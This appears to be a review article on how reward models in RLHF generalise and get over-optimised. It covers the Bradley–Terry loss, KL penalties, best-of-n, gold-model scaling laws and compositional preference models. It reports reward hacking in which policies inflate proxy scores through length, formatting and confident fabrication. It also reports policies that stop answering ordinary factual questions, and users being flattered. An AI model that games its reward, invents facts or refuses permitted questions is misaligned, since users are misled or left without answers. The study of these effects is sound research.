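# General and task-specific reward models: how well they generalise and how they are over-optimised

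## How reward models are trained, and three meanings of "general"

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like that response. Developers use it to train language models because human judgement is too slow and expensive to use at every step of training. People judge a limited set of responses, the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

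A reward model's score is only a stand-in for what people want, and training hard enough to raise it can produce responses that score well but read badly. Developers can make the reward general, by rewarding qualities that any text may have, such as coherence, variety or a suitable length, or they can fit it to a single task. It is far from obvious which kind generalises better to new tasks or which is harder to exploit.

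### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which a labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons between video clips to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. They found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could score one. Researchers at OpenAI later applied the method to text.

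To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for the responses and r for the score. The probability that a person prefers y1 is then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap gives a more confident prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

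Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller chose B, the loss is about 1.17, and training adjusts the scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly. Repeating this over tens of thousands of pairs produces a reward model.

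Adding 10 to both scores would not change the predicted preference in this example, because the formula uses only the gap between them. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states that any amount that depends only on the prompt can be added to every score for that prompt without changing the predicted preferences. The loss therefore does not make a score of 2 on a recipe mean the same as a score of 2 on a legal summary, which matters to anyone who hopes to use one scorer for everything.

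The formula also simplifies how people choose. It predicts that labellers almost never err when the gap in scores is large, but real people sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need exact probabilities because it only has to put responses in the right order. This is more true for some uses of the score than for others.

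### Two ways of using the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With no brake, the policy can drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, wrote the full reward as

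R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved in nats (units of the natural logarithm). If training has made a response twenty times as likely, the log ratio is about 3.0, and with β at 0.05 that response loses 0.15 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model trained. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026), it is still the most popular way to limit how far the policy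 moves.

A smaller β makes the policy much more sensitive to differences in reward. The policy that maximises this penalised reward multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, an exact form restated in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A one-point scoring error has the same effect as a one-point difference in quality.

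Best-of-n needs no further training of the policy. The developer samples n responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so Sun and Shen's point holds fully here. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a policy can still learn very slowly from a reward model with a perfect ranking if the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to generate.

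Best-of-n also moves the output away from the starting policy, and a simple formula gives the distance. Rank all possible responses by score and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw lands anywhere with equal chance. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. Since log u averages −1/n under it, the result is

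KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n.

That comes to about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 4.5 nats at n = 256. The distance grows slowly with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats. For years papers stated the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can do no more than always return the better one, so the divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula is close for long responses, where the same text hardly ever comes up twice in n draws.

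KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation in reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score, so four nats represents a different amount of optimisation in each method.

### A gold model in place of people

To find out when a rising score stops meaning better responses, a researcher would have to ask people to judge responses at many levels of optimisation and for many reward models. That is too expensive for most studies, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a second, larger reward model.

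Their design has become standard. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stands in for human judgement, and its score is the gold reward. It labels 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scores higher as preferred. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then train on those labels, and their scores are the proxy rewards. The researchers optimise a policy against a proxy, never against the gold model, and record both scores throughout. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further optimisation still raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking is the behaviour behind it, in which the policy earns proxy reward without the quality the reward was supposed to measure.

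Christiano and colleagues had already run some of their experiments with a synthetic labeller whose choices were based on the task's built-in reward. Essays, unlike Atari games, have no true score, so the gold model that Gao and colleagues used is itself a proxy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained that model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using the choices of about 40 contractors who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

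This leaves a fairly important blind spot for broad qualities. When people improved a Reddit summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested on these edits scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. If a gold model is biased towards longer answers and its proxies inherit that bias, the experiment will record padded answers as better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might prevent their results from carrying over to real settings. Later work still relies on this design, sometimes with a cross-check. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a gold model for most of its experiments and repeats some with labels from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, rather than human labels.

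### Where errors enter

The most damaging source of error is probably the shift between the responses a reward model was trained on and those it later scores. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will learn that longer answers are better at any length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues suspect this kind of failure is the main reason gold scores eventually fall, and in other experiments they had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

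A reward model also fits its own labels imperfectly because it has limited capacity and limited data. Increasing either brings only modest gains. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Some of the misfit behaves like random noise, so picking the response with the top score partly means picking the one whose noise happened to be high. In the simplest case Gao and colleagues work through, the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy score but cannot make it fall, so it does not explain falling gold scores.

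Even a reward model that fit its labels perfectly would miss what people want wherever labellers choose badly or want something different from users. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts intended. They also told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model was trained on different priorities from those used in that evaluation. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained from human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gold-model experiments cannot detect such errors because their labels are correct by definition.

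### Generalisation and resistance to over-optimisation

People say a reward model "generalises" when it ranks unseen responses correctly. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs that it orders as the labels do. Resistance to over-optimisation is a harder test because the reward model must stay correct on responses that were selected for their high scores.

A reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail when responses are optimised against it. In an invented example, a reward model is excellent except that it gives extremely high scores to responses with some quirk, perhaps a repeated phrase, which appears in one response in a thousand. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the quirk barely affects held-out accuracy. But best-of-16 sampling selects a response with the quirk about 1.6% of the time, and best-of-256 about 23% of the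 time. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further, because it can make the quirk common.

Real reward models also show that good transfer to new text doesn't guarantee reliable scores when a policy is optimised hard against the model. The largest Reddit-trained reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested on news articles agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries. Labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%, so the model transferred nearly as well as it could. Yet when the same team optimised policies hard against an earlier version of the reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. The comparison is loose, since the versions differed and the optimisation was done on Reddit posts.

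Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task, from over-optimisation, where the measure itself was never quite right. This distinction is a little too sharp. If the shift in responses causes most of the harm, as Gao and colleagues suspect, then over-optimisation is also largely a failure to generalise, in this case to the responses the optimiser selects. Held-out accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test. Razin and colleagues note that benchmarks can therefore mislead, since their pairs may be quite unlike the responses the policy generates during training.

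### Three meanings of "general"

The word "general" causes trouble of its own, because people apply it to three properties of a reward that need not go together.

A reward model can be called "general" in three senses. It may give a broad-quality reward, which scores properties that any text can have, such as length, variety, relevance and coherence. It may be a broad-data reward model, which learns from preferences on many tasks and may pick up any qualities from them. Or it may be deployed as the single model that scores the responses to every prompt.

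A reward model can be general in one sense without being general in the others. A program that counts words measures a property every text has and works on any task, but it has no training data. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues was trained on some 33,000 prompts, nearly half of them open-ended writing and the rest including question answering, brainstorming, chat and summarising, and it supplied the reward for all of them. But its labellers judged, among other things, whether a response did what its prompt asked, which depends on the prompt as well as the text. A coherence scorer trained only on Reddit summaries would combine a broad quality with narrow data. A developer could train a model on many tasks and then tune a separate copy for each, which gives broad data but no single scorer. One judge model can also score responses to every prompt while using a different rubric, a list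 of weighted written criteria, each time.

Surveys of the field can blur these distinctions. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes trained reward models as reusable across tasks, and methods without a reward model, including hand-written rules, as typically task-specific. That description fits a rule that checks the answer to a sum, but not the word counter, a simple hand-written rule that isn't specific to any task.

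Separating these meanings makes it possible to distinguish three positions on what a reward model should score. Some people favour broad qualities, because every task needs them and a reward with no task-specific detail has fewer ways to be wrong on a new task. Others want to fit the reward to the task, or even to the single prompt, because a good proof and a good eulogy have little in common and a vague criterion is easy to satisfy without doing the task well. A third group wants to let the data determine the qualities, by training one scorer on preferences from as many tasks as possible. The three groups disagree about whether length, variety and coherence are safe to reward, whether criteria that repeat from prompt to prompt are exploited more, and whether higher held-out accuracy protects against over-optimisation.

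## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

When a developer optimises a policy hard against a learned reward, quality rises with the score at first, then lags behind it, and in many experiments eventually falls. People who favour broad qualities, task-specific criteria or broad training data agree on this. Stiennon and colleagues saw quality fall in 2020 when they trained summarisers, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the curve carefully enough to fit equations to it.

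Gao and colleagues used prompts covering many kinds of instruction in their gold-model experiments. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward so that one unit was one standard deviation.

### Two equations for the gold reward

Both equations use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For best-of-n, the gold reward R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

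and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold reward peaks at β·e^(α/β − 1) when d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

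A small change in β can move the reinforcement learning peak a long way. If β falls enough to raise α/β from 3 to 4, the KL divergence at the peak rises by a factor of 7.4 in the reinforcement learning formula, compared with 1.8 in the best-of-n formula.

The table below gives a worked example of the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for illustration.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
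|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples give 90% of the best possible gain. Increasing the number of samples from 147 to 60,000, about 400 times as many, reduces the gain by a third while the proxy reward keeps rising. The decline is slow enough that, with these constants, a developer would have to draw about 24 million samples per prompt before quality fell back to its starting level.

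Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the gold reward well. This prediction is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. None of the formulas they tried fit the proxy reward, which grows roughly in line with d.

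The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. From a hundred, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which had nearly four times the sponge's proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes, which the gold model rated at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too.

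### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy but always used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and trained the proxy on 90,000 comparisons, keeping another 10,000 for testing. In reinforcement learning they could use the same α for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model mostly weakened and delayed the decline. In best-of-n both constants changed smoothly with size.

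More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, but a single pass through 8,000 gave a substantially higher one.

The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy faster. But they tested only two sizes, and both models were far weaker than today's. They warn that their equations may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

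At any given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. The researchers therefore switched it off in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

Developers can also pause to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model. If they split the same total distance d into k equal stages, the reinforcement learning formula gives βd log k more gold reward, assuming that α and β stay constant and the distances of the stages add up. Going from one stage to two would then add as much gold reward as going from two to four.

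### Selecting for noise

Part of the shortfall comes from picking responses with lucky errors. When the gold reward X and an independent error Z are both normally distributed, responses with a proxy reward of s have an average gold reward of

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of an unusually high score that reflects quality, and it shrinks as the error varies more.

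For example, suppose gold rewards and the proxy's errors both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The response with the highest proxy reward out of 16 then has an average proxy reward of about 2.5, half from its gold reward and half from error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead, the selected response's average proxy reward rises to about 5.6, but its average gold reward falls from about 1.25 to 0.56.

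This simple case also explains why the equations use the square root of KL divergence. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1 when n is large. Both rewards should therefore grow roughly in proportion to √KL. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward to this kind of noise, and the β term mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

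The effect of optimising against an imperfect reward model depends on whether its errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common. Some errors do no harm, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant added to every score. The same paper describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who show that quality can rise and then fall, but can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

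### Heavy-tailed errors

The probability that a heavy-tailed error exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme errors are more likely than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may give no protection when errors are heavy-tailed. The title comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

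Their argument rests on how little a policy has to diverge from its starting point to produce rare, very high scores more often. Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a proxy reward above x falls as 1/x³, a heavy tail. If the policy is changed so that 1% of its responses score above 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15 nats. Changing it so that 0.01% of responses score above 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. If the chance fell as e^(−x) instead, either change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

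If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the initial policy close to zero. Such a policy gets its high average from rare responses with extreme rewards. Almost all of its responses are ordinary, so their quality is hardly better than at the start.

Heavy-tailed errors also undermine plain selection, in which a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have sufficiently light tails and do not depend on quality, the average quality of the kept responses grows without limit as the threshold rises (assuming quality itself has no upper limit). If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, the average falls back to its level before selection, because nearly every response above a very high threshold scores that high because of a huge error.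 El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the outcome depends on the tail. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed rewards. They scored tens of thousands of random strings and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most of these tests, and one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would overrate. The best string they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They found no sign of the catastrophic case, though their search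 covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

Gao and colleagues found that quality falls, which independent light-tailed errors should not cause. Kwa and colleagues think it falls because errors depend on quality. An example adapted from their paper shows how this can happen. Quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses. For responses within one standard deviation of average, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Responses that score above 1 then have an average quality of about 0.74. Above 2 the average is 0.57, and above 3 it is 0.34. Most of the highest scores go to middling responses with lucky errors, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence and finds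 that the link between error and goal matters as well as the tail.

This seems a more useful lesson for reward design than the warning about heavy tails. The average size of a reward model's errors is, by itself, a poor guide to how much harm optimisation will do. If the reward model overrates padded or vague responses the most, optimisation will push the policy towards producing them.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

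Some methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Training raises this implicit reward for the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

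Direct alignment methods such as DPO over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the trained models' win rate rose and then fell. With weaker penalties, many runs did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. The largest declined less, and hardly at all with IPO, one of the two related methods.

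Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so these data don't establish which equation is correct. The hump appeared in a single narrow task here and across a wide mix of instructions in the earlier study, so neither narrow nor broad training data is enough to prevent it.

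Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how few constraints the comparisons impose. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible responses. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss only requires the first two to be equally likely, so a policy can satisfy it by splitting its probability evenly between them or by giving nearly all of it to the third. The same comparisons would also leave a separate reward model's score for the third response undetermined, but in DPO they leave the policy's own probabilities undetermined.

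### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer one. In a simplified model they prove that the gain in average gold reward over the starting policy is limited by

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. p measures the overlap between prompts, and so how far preference data from one prompt apply to another.

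The bound combines two limits. First, moving a policy by K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), however good the developer's information is. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average no more than 2pM suit a new prompt, and the comparisons provide no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about 2pM known candidates, whose normally distributed reward is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

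The table gives the data limit in standard deviations, assuming that K is large enough not to matter. The values of p are invented.

| Overlap (p) | 10,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 4.94 | 5.39 |
| 0.01 | 3.26 | 3.90 | 4.45 |
| 0.0001 | 1.48 | 2.47 | 3.26 |

With p at 0.01, a tenfold increase in comparisons, from 100,000 to a million, raises the ceiling by only 14%, from 3.90 to 4.45. With the larger dataset, it also makes sense to use a slightly larger KL budget, about 9.9 nats instead of 7.6, but optimising beyond that point cannot raise the ceiling. Extra data help much more when overlap is very low. With p at 0.0001, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by two thirds.

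Overlap and quantity enter the formula only as a product, so ten thousand comparisons with an overlap of 0.01 support the same gain as a million with an overlap of 0.0001. The formula describes the trade-off between a small set of task-specific data and a large general pool, but it does not show which is better in practice. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure and did not estimate it for any real dataset.

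The researchers tested how the gain grows with M. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, with 300 pairs for each prompt, so a larger dataset always meant more prompts. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples each, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

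For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The result also held when noise changed a third of the labels. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did very slightly better for the smallest proxy. Slow, roughly logarithmic growth is therefore well supported, though the exact formula is less certain. The theory also assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but those for the individual prompts examined were not quite normal. The experiments involved no policy training or human labels, so the result covers selecting and reweighting existing samples.

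### A plateau instead of a collapse

Aouad and colleagues measured the highest gold reward that optimising a proxy can reach. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, asked how much of the proxy reward gained in training is matched by gold reward. They trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models built from the same two families. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They trained the proxies on one pool of preference data, using fewer comparisons for the Qwen-based proxy so that both had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%.

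With both rewards on a common scale, the unbacked share of the gain is

1 − (rise in gold reward) / (rise in proxy reward).

The share of the proxy reward's gain that the gold reward does not match is 0 if the gold reward keeps pace, 1 if it does not move, and above 1 if it falls. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, this share ranged from 41% to 66% across the four pairings of policy and proxy. It was higher for the Llama policies, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a weaker starting model that could achieve less real improvement.

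The gold reward levelled off but did not collapse. In one run of the Qwen policy with the Qwen-based proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Across the main runs, it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which is plausible because Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without one and found that a penalty acts like early stopping. But the direct evidence is thin, since the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations in an exploratory run with a looser penalty, which is within the range of the main runs.

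Other experiments in 2026 still found declines, so developers can't count on a plateau. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy trained against an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model peaked and then kept getting worse. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used rubrics as the reward, the gold score on a set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

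In Wang and colleagues' study, two equally accurate proxy reward models produced policies with different faults. The researchers asked the policies about 300 invented studies, laws, novels and other things. Before reinforcement learning, the policies made up details in 83% and 95% of cases and left 10% and 21% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Training against the Qwen-based proxy raised the rate of made-up details to between 97% and 100%. Training against the Llama-based proxy cut it to 17% and 30%, but those policies left 67% and 98% of the factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

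The scores help to explain the difference, as optimisation amplified only the faults that earned extra reward. Neither proxy could check facts, but the Qwen-based proxy scored confident invention above honest uncertainty, whereas the Llama-based proxy scored invention lower in responses from the Qwen policies trained against that proxy. Both proxies gave about the same score whether or not a response flattered the user by going along with a wrong suggestion, although the gold reward was much lower when it did. The policies still went along with such suggestions after training, but not noticeably more than before.

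Surface features explain only part of the unbacked reward. Formatting accounted for 35% of it when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen-based proxy, but at most 4% with the Llama-based proxy. Growth in response length accounted for 14% to 30% across the four pairings, with the highest figure for policies whose answers grew from an average of 218 tokens to 847. These length estimates are correlational and overlap with the formatting figures. Together, length and the stylistic habits that the researchers could remove by rule explain at most about half of the unbacked reward.

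More preference data reduced the problem. In best-of-64 sampling, the unbacked share fell from 42% with proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. When the researchers replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random 20% of training responses, and subtracted a penalty where the proxy reward had been far too high, the policy's win rate against its starting version rose from 66.6% to 71.4%.

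## The case for scoring broad qualities

The *Rent-Seeking Language Models* experiments found that two equally accurate reward models can teach a policy quite different faults. One way to make the reward model less likely to pick up faults is to limit what it learns. It starts with a short list of qualities that any text can have and learns only how much each one counts, rather than learning from scratch what makes a response good.

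People's preferences seem to depend largely on a few qualities, such as relevance, detail and accuracy, that matter on nearly every task. A scorer restricted to those qualities has only a few weights to fit, so it cannot fit many chance patterns in its training data. It should therefore generalise better to new tasks and have fewer flaws for an optimiser to exploit. The claims about preferences and weights have fairly good support, but there has been much less direct testing of whether such a scorer generalises better or is harder to exploit.

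### How well a few qualities predict preferences

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. A logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results, then correctly predicted people's choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was correct on about 72%. With everything else equal, no single feature changed the chance that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points.

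One of the most predictive features was agreement with the user's own beliefs, so a quality that predicts preferences is not always worth rewarding. This arguably favours the design, because a developer can remove agreement from the list of qualities, whereas an ordinary reward model will learn to reward it from the data.

Fixed weights are crude, though, because a single weight on agreement would reward it equally whether the user was right or wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the earlier finding with HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the effect varied in size between datasets, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was appropriate.

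HH-RLHF contains one kind of task, so it can't show that the same qualities recur in other tasks. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. They had a model write criteria to explain why people preferred one response in a pair, and revise the criteria until a judge model using them picked the same response. They kept the criteria that differed most from one another. After 70 pairs of general chat, new criteria mostly repeated old ones, and the researchers sorted the roughly 60 they had kept under five headings.

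This one list also helped a 32-billion-parameter judge on other kinds of task. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose by 6.6 percentage points on chat, 2.6 on mathematics and 2.1 on code. The gains outside chat were small, and the judge was already right about 86% of the time without the list. Xie and colleagues found that 70 pairs were enough, but they stopped when new criteria became redundant in meaning, which doesn't prove that the existing ones covered everything people care about.

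### Why few weights should help

A standard approximation in statistics gives the cost of fitting weights to limited data. If a model with k weights has the right form and trains on N comparisons, where N is much larger than k, its average loss on new comparisons exceeds the best achievable by about

k / (2N).

With 14 weights and 10,000 comparisons, the excess loss is 0.0007, which is negligible beside the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random. With 500 comparisons, it would still be only 0.014. The approximation does not apply to a network with 3 billion parameters trained on 10,000 comparisons. Such a network can fit many patterns that happen to hold in its sample, and two networks trained on different samples may learn different patterns.

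But the score can be wrong even when the weights are fitted well. The list of qualities may omit something that matters, or the program that rates each quality may misjudge a response. More preference data wouldn't correct these errors, and an optimiser can exploit them. The small number of weights is also slightly misleading, since the ratings usually come from a language model with billions of parameters. Those parameters aren't fitted to the preference data, but the model still has its own weaknesses.

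### Compositional preference models

The main test of the argument comes from *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023). Its scorer uses separate prompts to have a language model rate a response from 1 to 10 on each of 13 qualities: helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, bias, repetitiveness, excessive length, neglect of the user's context, and neglect of the user's individual preferences. The scale is reversed for undesirable qualities, so a 10 for repetitiveness means "not repetitive". The response's length in tokens is a fourteenth feature.

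The researchers rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data. Writing r_c for the rescaled value of feature c and λ_c for its weight, the score is

R(x, y) = λ_1 r_1(x, y) + … + λ_14 r_14(x, y),

and the probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is σ(R(x, y1) − R(x, y2)), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. Logistic regression finds the 14 weights from preference pairs, with a penalty that discourages large weights.

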